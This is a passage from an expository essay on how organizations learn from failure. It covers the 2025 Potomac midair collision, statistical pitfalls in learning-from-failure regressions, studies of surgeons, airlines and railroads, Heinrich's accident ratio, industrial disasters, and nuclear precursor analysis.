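Aviation doesn't always live up to the example it sets for hospitals. On the evening of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on board the two aircraft died. It was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). (The NTSB is the National Transportation Safety Board.)

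The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted helicopter route along the river's east bank that crossed the approach to runway 33, where the jet was landing. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report on the accident, calculates that a helicopter over the shoreline at the maximum altitude of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on a normal approach. The gap was smaller farther out over the river. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet because the helicopter was above its limit.

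Several organizations had records that pointed to the danger.

| Record | Who could use it | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| Radar data on aircraft that came close together | The FAA and a data-sharing program that it supports | 15,214 encounters between airliners and helicopters within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically, October 2021 to December 2024 |
| Flight tracks | The FAA | 260 of 523 helicopter flights on the northern part of Route 4 went above the limit at some point, January 2024 to January 2025 |
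| Mandatory reports by controllers | The FAA and the data-sharing program | 90 close calls between airplanes and helicopters, 2013 to 2024 |
| Voluntary reports by airline pilots | Airlines and the data-sharing program | 85 close calls, February 2020 to October 2024 |
| Reports to NASA's system | Anyone | 33 close calls, 1988 to 2024 |
| Army near-miss reports | The Army | None near the airport |

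The figure of 15,214 encounters can overstate the danger. The radar data don't show when a pilot had seen the other aircraft and agreed to stay clear of it, a routine practice called visual separation. Only 85 of the encounters were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

Cockpit collision alarms were also reassuringly rare near the airport, but their low rate was not evidence that the approach to runway 33 was safe. Airliners there received 13.9 instructions to climb or descend per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally. The equipment doesn't issue these instructions to a descending airliner below 900 feet, so it could not have issued one at the height where the two aircraft met.

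### What the controllers had proposed

Air traffic controllers at the airport had identified the problem long before the accident. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in 2013, a group of controllers proposed moving Route 4 east, over a highway and away from the runway 33 approach. Members of the group told the NTSB that they never got a formal answer, though one recalled hearing that the route had to stay for continuity of government or security reasons. The NTSB could not find any record of the proposal or a reply, so this account depends on the controllers' memories.

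The group tried a smaller change in 2022. It asked the FAA to mark three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including the place where the aircraft later collided. The FAA refused because its charting rules used "hotspots" only for places on the ground. FAA managers were also supposed to review the helicopter routes every year, but the agency could not produce any record of them doing so.

### Why nothing changed

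The controllers' skill made the danger harder to see. When a jet was landing on runway 33, they usually told helicopters on Route 4 to wait, although no procedure required them to. One Army pilot had flown the route about 200 times and met traffic for that runway fewer than ten times, and each time a controller had told him to hold. It had "never even crossed his mind" that he might conflict with a landing jet. Most of the Army pilots interviewed thought that staying below the maximum altitude would keep them clear, but in practice their safety depended on a controller remembering to intervene.

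Using runway 33 was a workaround. Jets often arrived on the main runway too close together to leave room for departures, so controllers asked some of them to land on runway 33 instead. This kept traffic moving but sent those jets across the helicopter route, much as the nurse's borrowed linen moved the shortage to another ward. In 2023 the regional control facility asked to reduce arrivals on the main runway from 36 to 32 an hour in good weather. A tower manager said that district managers had called the request "too political". On the night of the accident, 9 of the last 16 arrivals were closer together than the tower had asked for. A controller asked one jet to switch to runway 33, but its crew declined. The next crew accepted, and their jet collided with the helicopter.

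Most of the organizations involved had only part of the evidence. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, could not see the FAA's radar data on close encounters. The Army didn't ask for FAA data. It also had no program for monitoring its helicopters' flights, because the military had not funded one. Helicopter crews often didn't know they had set off an alarm in an airliner. When one operator found out its helicopters had been setting off these alarms, it changed its procedures.

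The FAA had most of the data, so lack of access can't explain its inaction. But it had not been using its records to count close encounters or flights above the route limits. Its software flagged 874 encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. They mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, but two aircraft can pass very close together without breaking one, especially when the route brings them together.

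The NTSB named the position of the route and the FAA's failure to act on recommendations as part of the probable cause. It also blamed the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, the control tower's workload, and altimeter errors that the Army had not explained to its pilots. Moving the route would have protected against all of these at that location. The FAA removed that section of the route from its charts about six weeks after the accident. This suggests the change had been feasible before the accident, although other agencies were probably more willing to accept it after 67 deaths.

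The NTSB has recommended that the FAA define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of such encounters, and promptly tell the operators involved. This would help an airline or an Army unit that doesn't know about a danger. The controllers who wanted to move Route 4 already knew about it, but they couldn't change the chart themselves or make their managers answer them.

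## What airlines, railways and surgeons measurably learned

Individual cases such as the collision over the Potomac show how learning can break down, but not how often organizations learn. To estimate that, researchers use the records of many airlines, railroads or surgeons to check whether results improve after a failure. Most of these studies find that they do, but researchers who watch people at work, as Tucker and Edmondson watched nurses, find that organizations rarely learn from failure. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, argue that a flaw in the usual statistical method may explain part of the disagreement.

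### The standard regression

A regression estimates how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome. Studies of learning from failure commonly use this one:

chance of failure now = a + b × past successes + c × past failures + d × controls + error

In a study of surgeons, a failure might be the death of a patient, and *a* would be the baseline risk of death. Past successes and past failures are running totals of the surgeon's earlier operations, and *b* and *c* are the changes in risk associated with one more success and one more failure. The controls are other things that affect the risk, such as the patient's age, and *d* is the weight given to each. The error is whatever the other terms don't explain, including luck.

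If surgeons learn from their failures, *c* should be negative. With a baseline risk of 5 percent and a *c* of −0.2 percentage points, a surgeon who had lost ten patients would operate at a risk of 3 percent, other things being equal. If *c* is more negative than *b*, researchers conclude that surgeons learn more from a failure than from a success.

Many studies also give each surgeon or company its own baseline, in effect comparing each with its own average. A dangerous airline has many accidents both early and late in its record, so without separate baselines, earlier accidents would seem to cause later ones.

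### How random data can look like learning

Bennett and Snyder tried the regression on data that contained no learning. They generated 1,000 outcomes at random, each with a 1 percent chance of failure, so *b* and *c* should both have been zero. In one sequence, which had six failures, the regression estimated *c* at −0.031. Each failure appeared to cut the chance of another by about 3 percentage points, although that chance was only 1 percent.

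The running totals cause this. Suppose someone cuts the sequence after every failure. Within each piece, the total of past failures stays the same, the total of past successes climbs, and the only failure comes at the end. Failures therefore coincide with high totals of past successes, and *b* comes out positive, as if past successes made failure more likely. The next piece starts with a run of successes, although the total of past successes is as high as before. Only the total of past failures has changed, rising by one, so the regression attributes the improvement to the past failure.

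Running totals also make the usual test of statistical significance unreliable, because early luck stays in every later total. On the random data, the test gave a false alarm about half the time, when it should have done so 5 percent of the time.

Comparing each organization with its own average can produce the same illusion. Suppose 1,000 identical clinics each perform one operation a year for two years. Every operation has a 10 percent chance of failing, and nobody learns anything.

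| First-year result | Clinics | Failure rate, year 1 | Failure rate, year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 100 | 100% | 10% | 90 points better |
| Success | 900 | 0% | 10% | 10 points worse |

The clinics that failed in the first year did so by bad luck, and in the second year they failed as often as the others. But their failure rate fell by 100 percentage points relative to the others', so a regression that compares each clinic with its own average, and allows for any change common to all clinics between the two years, estimates *c* at exactly −1. Taken literally, this means that one failure lowers a clinic's risk by 100 percentage points, when the risk was only ever 10%. The estimate is misleading because the first-year failures count toward the unlucky clinics' averages, which makes an ordinary second year look like an improvement.

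When researchers follow each clinic for longer, one unlucky year affects the clinic's average less, so the distortion shrinks, but it can still be large in real studies. Bennett and Snyder took the records of 41,704 liver transplants at 99 US centers, an average of about 420 per center, and replaced the real outcomes with random ones, giving every patient the same 1.18 percent chance of dying within a day. In their regression, each death still appeared to lower the risk to later patients by about 0.35 percentage points, nearly a third of the total risk.

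They then ran the regression on the real deaths and got about 0.17 points, only half of what chance alone had produced. Without that comparison, the figure would have looked like strong evidence that transplant centers learn from failure, because it easily passed the usual test of significance.

Their remedy is to count only failures, and only those from a short recent period. On simulated data, this method estimated zero learning, on average, when there was none, and the correct amount when they had built some in. On 111,619 transplants at 154 centers, it showed no sign of learning. A patient whose operation followed a death was about 70 percent more likely to die within a day than other patients, though the margin of error was wide. Deaths further back made no clear difference.

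A death probably doesn't cause the next one. The same tired team or faulty equipment could cause both. The remedy also covers only the next few operations, so it would miss a center that reviewed a death carefully and changed its procedures six months later. Bennett and Snyder accept that learning from failure may well happen, but object to one way of demonstrating it.

The flaw predictably makes an organization's own failures look helpful and its own successes look harmful. Findings in the opposite direction are therefore more trustworthy than findings that match this bias. Findings about other organizations' failures are also less affected, since those failures don't enter an organization's own average.

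### Surgeons and their own failures

*Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (KC, Staats and Gino, 2013) is a well-known study with a contrary result. It covered 71 heart surgeons in Massachusetts who were learning to perform bypass surgery on a beating heart instead of stopping it, as the older technique required. The data included 6,516 operations from October 1999 to September 2009. They began soon after the technique was introduced, so they cover most of the period when the surgeons had the most to learn. The study counted an operation as a failure if the patient died in the hospital afterward, which happened in about 3 percent of cases.

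The researchers allowed for each patient's age and illnesses, for constant differences between surgeons and between hospitals, and for the month of the operation. Their coefficients translate into these changes in the odds that the next patient dies:

| One more past event | Change in the odds of death |
|---|---|
| The surgeon's own patient died | 19 percent higher |
| The surgeon's own patient survived | 0.7 percent lower |
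| A colleague's patient died at the same hospital | 3.5 percent lower |
| A colleague's patient survived at the same hospital | No detectable change |

(Dahlin and colleagues, in their review of the field, cite this paper for the claim that surgeons' past failures improved their later operations. The paper reports the opposite.)

Surgeons still improved with practice, because successes were so much more common than deaths. In 100 operations, a surgeon would have about 97 successes and 3 deaths. On these coefficients, they would together lower the odds of death by about 17 percent. A separate estimate that counts operations regardless of outcome gives about 20 percent.

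The flaw in the regression can't easily explain this result, since it would have made surgeons' own failures look helpful and so hidden some of the harm. KC and colleagues thought their records were long enough to make such bias negligible. The liver data suggest they were too optimistic, because each surgeon had performed only about 92 of the operations on average, far fewer than a transplant center.

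The explanation for the harm is less certain. KC and colleagues argue that people tend to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on those people. A surgeon who blames a death on how sick the patient was has little reason to change anything, and may go on using a flawed technique with more conviction than before. The researchers had no record of what surgeons thought about their patients' deaths, so the study did not test this explanation directly.

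Other explanations remain possible, because separate baselines remove only the differences between surgeons that stay constant over time. A surgeon whose eyesight is failing, or who has begun to accept more difficult patients, will lose patients and go on to lose more. KC and colleagues checked the records and found that a surgeon's earlier failures were unrelated to how sick later patients were. But the records don't include everything a surgeon sees, and the whole study rests on roughly 200 deaths, fewer than three per surgeon.

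A surgeon's own failures did less damage to later results when the surgeon had more past successes. Based on the estimated coefficients, a surgeon would need about 276 past successes before another failure stopped predicting worse results. That is about three times the average number of operations per surgeon in the data.

Davis, in *Tepper School Study Finds Not All Failures Lead to Learning*, describes a later study in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Clark universities followed more than 300 California surgeons at 133 hospitals between 2003 and 2018. The surgeons' results improved as patient deaths accumulated, up to a point, and then got worse. The turning point came later for surgeons with elite training, certified expertise or a specialty. The researchers suggest that each failure gives surgeons something to learn from but also reduces their motivation to learn, and that the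 loss of motivation eventually outweighs the benefit.

If the study relied on running totals, the early improvement is more doubtful than the later decline, because running totals alone could produce it. The later decline agrees with the findings from Massachusetts. However, neither study is about small failures. As Davis notes, a patient's death probably provokes stronger feelings and more excuses than a failure with lower stakes, so an engineer who has to explain a fifth software fault may react quite differently from a surgeon who has lost a fifth patient.

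### Airlines and the variety of causes

An airline can respond to an accident in ways an individual can't, for example by comparing it with accidents that other crews had. Haunschild and Sullivan asked which accidents and incidents an airline learns most from. They thought varied causes might force managers to look for a condition the events shared, as happened at the airline that prized on-time departure. But they also considered the opposite view, that people learn better from simple events because simple events are easier to understand.

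The data covered all 310 US commercial airlines from 1983 to 1997, with 1,346 accidents and incidents. Two coders read each official report and sorted the causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error, maintenance error and turbulence. A 1997 Southwest accident is an example of an event with varied causes. Birds flew into an engine, the pilot rejected the takeoff improperly, and a flight attendant ordered an evacuation without telling the captain, consulting the other attendants or locating the suspected fire, which did not exist. The airline had also failed to train the whole crew to work together. One passenger was seriously injured and four had minor injuries.

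Haunschild and Sullivan measured variety with an index from information theory:

variety = −Σ p × ln(p)

Here *p* is the share of causes in each category, and the formula adds up the results for all categories. If every cause belongs to one category, the index is zero. Two mechanical faults and a pilot error give 0.64, while a mechanical fault, a pilot error and a maintenance error give 1.10. The researchers calculated the index for each event and for all of an airline's events combined.

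Airlines whose accidents and incidents had more varied causes over the previous three years had fewer accidents and incidents afterward. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes within individual events went with 0.88 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures. The same increase in variety across events went with 1.66 fewer. Both differences are substantial relative to the average rate of 4.07.

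A fall of 1.66 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures can't apply equally to every airline, because the twelve largest carriers had only 1.18. When Haunschild and Sullivan separated the airlines by type, they found the benefit of variety across events among specialists, which have few types of aircraft, but not among generalists, which have mixed fleets. Southwest counts as a specialist despite its size because it flew only one type.

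The researchers suggest that a complex organization is already overloaded with varied information and has more internal politics that can distort an investigation. This is plausible, but specialists also had more room to improve, with 7.42 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures against 2.82 for generalists.

Airlines learned much less from repeated failures of the same kind. An airline that had already had many events with a given cause was no less likely to have more of them, except when the events had only that cause. A large number of minor failures is therefore not necessarily instructive, because fifty similar events may hold little more information than five.

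Bennett and Snyder list this study among those that use a suspect kind of regression. It is less vulnerable than most, because Haunschild and Sullivan counted only the last three years of an airline's events instead of its whole history, and because their main finding concerns the variety of events rather than their number. But variety across events is hard to separate from the number of events, because an airline with one event has little chance to show it. The correlation between the two was 0.82. An airline that has had an unlucky few years will have many events with varied causes, and its next few years will probably be better whatever it does. The finding about variety within events is safer, because having more events doesn't by itself raise an airline's score on that measure.

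The study has two limitations as evidence about learning from small failures. The researchers left out 929 of the 2,710 yearly records because the airline had had no accidents or incidents in the preceding three years, so the main results describe airlines that already had something to learn from, although the researchers adjusted statistically for this selection. When they analyzed accidents and incidents separately, they related past accidents to later accidents and past incidents to later incidents. They did not test whether an airline that learned from its incidents had fewer accidents.

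### Which near misses airlines learn from

In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) studied US airlines from 1990 to 2007. They found that airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that carried no clear warning.

According to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, an airline learned from a near miss if the event belonged to a recognized category and people knew that such events had caused accidents. An engine fire would presumably meet both conditions, but a landing that was too steep and too fast might meet neither if the aircraft stopped in time.

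On March 5, 2000, Southwest Flight 1455 made such an approach to Burbank, California. The Boeing 737 ran off the end of the runway, broke through a 14-foot metal blast fence, crossed a street and stopped near a gas station. Pilots had made this kind of approach before without trouble, and investigators concluded that a longer runway would probably have prevented the accident with everything else the same. The landing would then have been normal, and the airline would have had nothing to examine.

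Airlines improved after one kind of near miss and not after the other, which fits the experiments in which people treated a harmless near miss as a success. The pattern also extends those results to real companies, whose safety departments might have been expected to correct the mistake. The flaw in the regression is a poor explanation for the difference. Comparing each airline with its own average casts doubt on the finding that airlines improved after their own accidents, but any resulting bias should affect both kinds of near miss in much the same way.

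It is harder to dismiss the possibility that some of the near misses nobody calls dangerous are of kinds that rarely lead to accidents, since people call a kind dangerous when it has led to accidents before. An airline could respond well to those near misses without becoming measurably safer. Regulators are also more likely to demand changes after a familiar kind of event, so they may have caused some of the improvement after obvious near misses.

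Even a clear count of near misses can be hard to interpret. Georgetown University describes a month of surveillance data from four airports, which recorded pairs of aircraft on the ground coming within three seconds of a possible collision, though none collided.

| Airport | Near collisions | Encounters between aircraft | Near collisions per 100,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York JFK | 8 | 148,883 | 5.4 |
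| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8.3 |
| Minneapolis–St. Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30.4 |

Atlanta had the most near collisions and Memphis by far the highest rate. Madsen and his co-authors ask whether an airport with many such events is more likely to have a collision, or whether its controllers are better at keeping aircraft close together safely. The counts can't show which is true. They are also so small that one or two fewer events in the month would have made Memphis look considerably better.

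### Learning from other people's failures

The evidence on learning from other organizations' failures is more encouraging, because an organization that learns only from its own accidents has to have them first. The flaw in the regression also affects this evidence less.

Baum and Dahlin (2007), in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, studied the accident costs of the largest US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. They proposed that a railroad compares its accident rate with an aspiration level, the rate it regards as acceptable. Railroads benefited more from their own experience when their accident rate was close to this level, and more from other railroads' experience when it was well above or below it.

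Baum and Dahlin interpret this as a change in how managers search for solutions, in which they refine what they already do when performance is near the target and search more widely when it is not. The finding about a railroad's own experience is open to Bennett and Snyder's objection, because Baum and Dahlin used running totals of operations and accidents, though in logarithmic form. The finding about other railroads' experience is less open to that objection. But the industry's total experience only grows, and track, signals and trains also improve over time, so researchers can easily mistake general progress for learning from others.

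In *My Accident or Yours?*, a newer analysis of the same industry and years, Dahlin and Baum (2025) examined how railroads learned from accidents. A railroad could analyze its own accidents, copy another railroad's response to an accident, adopt the recommendations of an outside investigating agency, or follow new regulations based on industry-wide accident patterns. They found that railroads learned more from others' accidents than from their own, and that outside recommendations and regulation accounted for the effect. General progress is a less likely explanation because the benefit came through those two channels. They conclude that learning from failures is too important to leave to organizations on their own.

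An outside investigator can compare accidents at many companies, which a railroad cannot, and has less reason to protect any of them. The investigator's recommendations also tell managers what to change, which is more useful than knowing only that a competitor had a crash. The crew of TWA Flight 514 had not even heard about United's near miss.

The surgeons in Massachusetts also seemed to benefit from their colleagues' failures, but the evidence is weak. The 3.5 percent fall in the odds of death after a colleague's failure was significant only by a lenient test, and it disappeared when KC and colleagues added further terms to the regression. Failures at other hospitals had no detectable effect, so any real benefit may depend on working near the person who failed, or on a change the hospital made for everyone.

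Haunschild and Sullivan found a similar contrast among airlines. Generalists had fewer accidents and incidents as the whole industry accumulated experience, while specialists did not. Large carriers with mixed fleets are more likely to have departments that study other airlines' accidents, and regulators may put more pressure on them. But Haunschild and Sullivan measured industry experience by the total miles all airlines had flown, which rises every year as aircraft and weather forecasts improve. They acknowledge that their measure includes such technical improvements.

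According to KC and colleagues, a 2007 study by Kim and Miner found that banks can also learn from other banks' near failures. The count of other banks' troubles doesn't include a bank's own survival, so the artefact is again a minor concern. The larger difficulty is applying the result to near misses in transport, because a bank usually comes close to failing in public, whereas many near misses on a railway are known only to the driver.

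### How organizations forget

Studies usually test whether an organization improved after a failure, and less often how long the improvement lasted. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, argue that companies alternate between learning and forgetting. A serious error shifts a company's focus toward safety and away from other goals, such as innovation and efficiency.

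They tested this on 146 drug companies, of which a third had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004. One of the researchers explains in Avnet's *Never Again…* that after an error companies applied for significantly fewer patents and tested their drugs more. They also published more articles on the results of their trials, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don’t some organizations learn?*

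The extra care then faded because the press and the public moved on, and new products or cost cuts began to seem more urgent. The company's success in preventing a similar failure also gave its managers a false sense of security. Like people who read a near miss as proof of safety, they misread a good outcome, but theirs had come from real precautions, which they then relaxed.

Patents and trials indicate what companies were paying attention to, not whether their drugs became safer. Patents could also fall after an error simply because lawsuits and recalls take money and staff away from research, whatever managers have learned. The University of Texas at Austin's *Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) presents the cycle as common to organizations in all industries and mentions NASA and BP, but the test covered only drug companies.

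In other industries, the learning does show signs of fading. In Madsen's study of coal mines, the improvement after a fatal accident had disappeared by about the fifth year. Haunschild and Sullivan counted an airline's past accidents and incidents in several ways, including its entire record since 1983. The best-fitting count used only the last three years and gave the oldest year a third of the weight of the most recent. Airlines may have forgotten the older events, or competitors may have adopted the same fixes by then, so that the airline was still safer than before but no longer stood out.

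## Whether small and serious failures share causes

An airline that learns to prevent minor incidents will have fewer crashes only if the two share causes. Safety researchers call the assumption that minor and serious failures share causes the common-cause hypothesis. If a railway's near misses came mostly from tired drivers and its fatal accidents mostly from cracked rails, managers could act on every near-miss report and still prevent few deaths.

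The belief that fewer close calls lead to fewer accidents is accepted in accident prevention, according to Morell and colleagues, who reviewed the research for the US railroads' close call program. Wright (2002), in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, traced this belief to a 1931 book and concluded that nobody had tested it properly.

### Heinrich's ratio

H. W. Heinrich, who had spent most of his career in insurance, wrote *Industrial Accident Prevention*. He wanted employers to deal with accidents that hurt nobody as well as with serious injuries. He estimated from insurance claims that out of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and 1 causes a disabling injury. Safety trainers usually draw this as a triangle with the disabling injury at the top.

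Later researchers found other ratios. Frank Bird analyzed about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies and found 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 harmless incidents for every serious injury. A study of West German records estimated 70,000 near accidents for each death. The ratio also depends on the job. A train usually either misses a track worker or kills him, so track workers have few minor injuries.

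Heinrich also reviewed more than 50,000 accident reports and found much the same causes behind major injuries, minor injuries and accidents without injury. His evidence was weak because he gave each accident only one cause, apparently chose the causes himself, and did not check whether others would have chosen the same ones.

The claim was missing from later editions, and Dan Petersen and Nestor Roos rejected it in the 1980 edition, which they revised after Heinrich's death. They pointed out that handling materials accounted for 25 percent of temporary disabilities but only 6 percent of deaths and permanent total disabilities. Electricity accounted for 13 percent of deaths and permanent total disabilities but almost none of the temporary ones. These figures group accidents by type, so an underlying cause such as poor training could still be common to both types. But an employer who set priorities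 by counting injuries would spend a lot on preventing lifting injuries and very little on electrical safety.

### A ratio does not show a shared cause

Wright argues that people on both sides of the debate have confused Heinrich's ratio with his claim about causes. Suppose 300 people trip on a factory's stairs every year and one person is electrocuted. The ratio could stay the same for decades, but better handrails would not prevent the electrocution.

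The ratio can also change while the causes stay the same. If a railway rebuilds its junctions so that a train passing a red signal is less likely to cross another train's path, fewer of these errors will end in collisions, even though drivers are as distracted as before.

Researchers need data on causes to test whether small and serious failures share them. A Finnish study from 1998 found that the death rate in construction rose after building activity declined, and concluded that fatal accidents have different causes from other accidents. Wright objects that its data covered production, employment and numbers of accidents, but not the accidents' causes.

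### The test on British railways

Wright collected 240 incidents from one British train company. Of these, 17 had killed or injured someone, 25 had caused only damage, and 198 were near misses. She read the report on each incident and recorded every cause she could identify, using a list of 21 types that included lapses of attention, broken rules, poor training, bad procedures and equipment faults. She recorded 750 causes in total and compared each type's share at the three levels of severity.

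Eighteen of the 21 causes showed no statistically significant difference. The other three were more common in the incidents that killed or injured people:

| Cause | Share of causes, deaths and injuries | Share of causes, near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 16.6% | 6.9% |
| Knowledge-based errors (wrong decisions in unfamiliar situations) | 10.2% | 2.3% |
| Training | 7.7% | 0.7% |

Wright concluded that the results gave the hypothesis "qualified support". Three of the 21 causes were exceptions, and together they made up about 35 percent of the causes of deaths and injuries but only 10 percent of the causes of near misses. A company that set its priorities by its near misses would have paid little attention to training.

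The difference may come from the methods of investigation. A formal panel with witnesses and technical experts examined every death or injury, while most near misses came from confidential interviews with drivers. Wright suspects that managers look for faults in training and procedures because they expect to find them, and that drivers often don't know they have made a knowledge-based error. The panels also examined 11 near misses, which would allow a fairer comparison, but that is too few to settle the question.

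The similarities are open to doubt too. The 17 most serious incidents supplied only 78 of the 750 causes, so the test could easily have missed real differences. Wright also used a stricter standard of significance than usual because she was making many comparisons. This is good practice when a researcher hopes to find a difference, but here it made the hypothesis easier to support. When she sorted the causes into four broad groups, she found no significant difference in any of them, but two would have differed significantly by the usual 5 percent standard.

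Morell and colleagues cite Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf's 2004 article on the railway test as showing that near misses and accidents have common causal pathways. That claim is stronger than the thesis justifies. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) tested the hypothesis again, using Dutch records of trains that had passed signals at danger, and found the same patterns of causes in accidents and near misses. The hypothesis is most plausible for this kind of event, because whether a missed signal ends in a collision depends a good deal on luck.

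### Good injury records before disasters

The strongest evidence against using minor accidents to judge the risk of serious ones comes from oil and chemical companies. On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower. Fuel escaped through a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates at its US refineries for evidence that its chemical processes were safely controlled.

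On the evening of April 20, 2010, a well blew out at the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Managers from BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, were visiting that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to keep a worker off the job.

The same problem appears at chemical plants even without a disaster. Wright cites a 1993 study that found little or no correlation between injuries that kept people off work and leaks of dangerous substances. The safety researcher Andrew Hale found that almost all such injuries at a Dutch chemical plant happened during activities like walking around the site and using the stairs.

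A simple calculation shows how an injury record can improve while the danger stays almost the same. Suppose a plant has 1,000 minor events a year. Of these, 900 are slips and trips, of which 1 in 100,000 is fatal, and 100 are leaks, of which 1 in 1,000 causes a fatal explosion. The expected number of fatal accidents per year is

900 × 0.00001 + 100 × 0.001 = 0.109.

If new handrails and better floors prevent nine in ten of the slips and trips, minor events fall by 81 percent, from 1,000 to 190. The expected number of fatal accidents falls by only about 7 percent, to 0.1009, because nearly all the danger came from leaks.

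Small failures could still have served as warnings in these cases. The US Chemical Safety Board found that there had already been eight serious releases of flammable material from the vent stack at Texas City, and that the tower had overfilled during most earlier startups. BP had not investigated these events. Four months before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, a Transocean crew in the North Sea relied on a successful pressure test, as the Deepwater Horizon crew later did. The tested barrier then failed, and the North Sea crew lost control of the well but shut it in time. The national commission on the oil spill found that Transocean's warning about the event never reached the Deepwater Horizon.

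Cooke describes a similar history at a Shell chemical plant in Deer Park, Texas, where a shaft blew out of a valve in 1997 and the escaping gas exploded. The same kind of valve had failed in the same way several times before, at Deer Park and other Shell plants.

Hale proposes a narrower hypothesis that fits this evidence better. He would draw a separate triangle for each type of accident instead of one for all of them, so a small leak would count as a warning of an explosion but a fall on the stairs would not. Only near misses that could have become serious would then be likely to share causes with serious accidents. Someone still has to judge which near misses those are, and the people who report them may not judge this reliably. In the British confidential reporting system that Wright used, reporters thought a third of their incidents could have killed someone.

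### Accidents that no single failure reveals

Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that disasters in some systems come from several small failures that interact in ways nobody foresaw. Such systems are complex, meaning their parts can affect one another in many ways, and tightly coupled, meaning trouble spreads quickly from one part to the next. A plant with 1,000 components has about 166 million possible combinations of three. Operators may see each component fail harmlessly many times without learning what happens when a particular three fail together.

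His leading example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The pumps that supplied water to cool the reactor stopped, and someone had left valves closed on the backup supply. A relief valve then stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested that it had shut. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back its emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

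Even this accident had a precursor in September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve in time. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors warned colleagues about the operators' mistake, but the warning did not reach Three Mile Island. The near miss lacked some of the failures at Three Mile Island but shared the most dangerous combination, a stuck valve and operators who misread it.

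The main reply to Perrow comes from researchers who study high-reliability organizations, which run dangerous technology with few serious accidents. Karlene Roberts, for example, studied nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. According to Cooke, these researchers accept that accidents may be normal but argue that organizations can prevent the serious ones. The organizations they admire constantly look for small failures, distrust simple explanations, keep backup staff and equipment, and defer to whoever knows most about a problem.

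This approach can work even if nobody foresees the fatal combination. Suppose a disaster requires three independent faults, each present 10 percent of the time. All three coincide 1/1,000 of the time. If the staff find and repair each fault twice as quickly, each is present only 5 percent of the time and all three coincide 1/8,000 of the time, so the disaster is one-eighth as likely.

Perrow's followers doubt that organizations can learn this well. Scott Sagan, who studied near misses with US nuclear weapons, argued that causes are often ambiguous, investigations are political, people cover up mistakes, and organizations keep secrets from one another. The calculation also fails if the faults aren't independent, since a single rushed maintenance shift could cause all three.

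One of the few statistical tests partly supports Perrow. Cooke describes a 2001 study by Wolf of 36 oil refineries, in which the more complex refineries tended to spill hazardous materials more often. Injury and illness rates were not significantly related to complexity, which is further evidence that injuries and spills have different causes. But Wolf did not measure how well each refinery practiced the habits of high-reliability organizations, so the study can't show whether those habits would have offset the effects of complexity. Some of the simpler refineries also reported no spills and supplied no injury data, so they may have kept poor records.

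Cooke tries to reconcile the two theories. He accepts that complex systems will always produce incidents, but argues that an organization can make them less severe by learning from each one. Thoroman, Salmon and Goode (2020), in *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses*, also state the hypothesis in a form closer to Perrow's thinking, in which similar networks of factors contribute to near misses and accidents. Investigators using this version have to compare how causes combine as well as how often each one appears.

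### Scoring near misses at nuclear plants

Precursor analysis allows for some small failures being more informative than others. Engineers map the possible paths to an accident in advance, and when something goes wrong, they calculate how likely it was to continue along one of those paths. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began doing this in 1979, a year after an expert group recommended it. The program began shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

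Nuclear power plants must report certain events to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose staff screen the reports and analyze the ones that might matter. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 165 reports in 2024, of which the initial screening removed 141. For each remaining event, analysts match the observed failures to the accident paths in a computer model of the plant, then calculate the chance of severe damage to the reactor core given those failures. An event counts as a precursor if this chance is at least 1 in a million.

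Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power and one of its two backup generators fails to start. The other generator works, and nothing is damaged. In the model, the core would have been damaged if the other generator had also failed and the operators had not restored power in time. If the chance of the generator failing is 1 in 50, and the chance of the operators then being too late is 1 in 4, the score is

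1/50 × 1/4 = 1/200.

The score depends on why the first generator failed. If contaminated fuel caused the failure and both generators use the same tank, the chance of the second one failing might be 1 in 2. The score would then be 1 in 8, even though the event would have looked the same from the control room.

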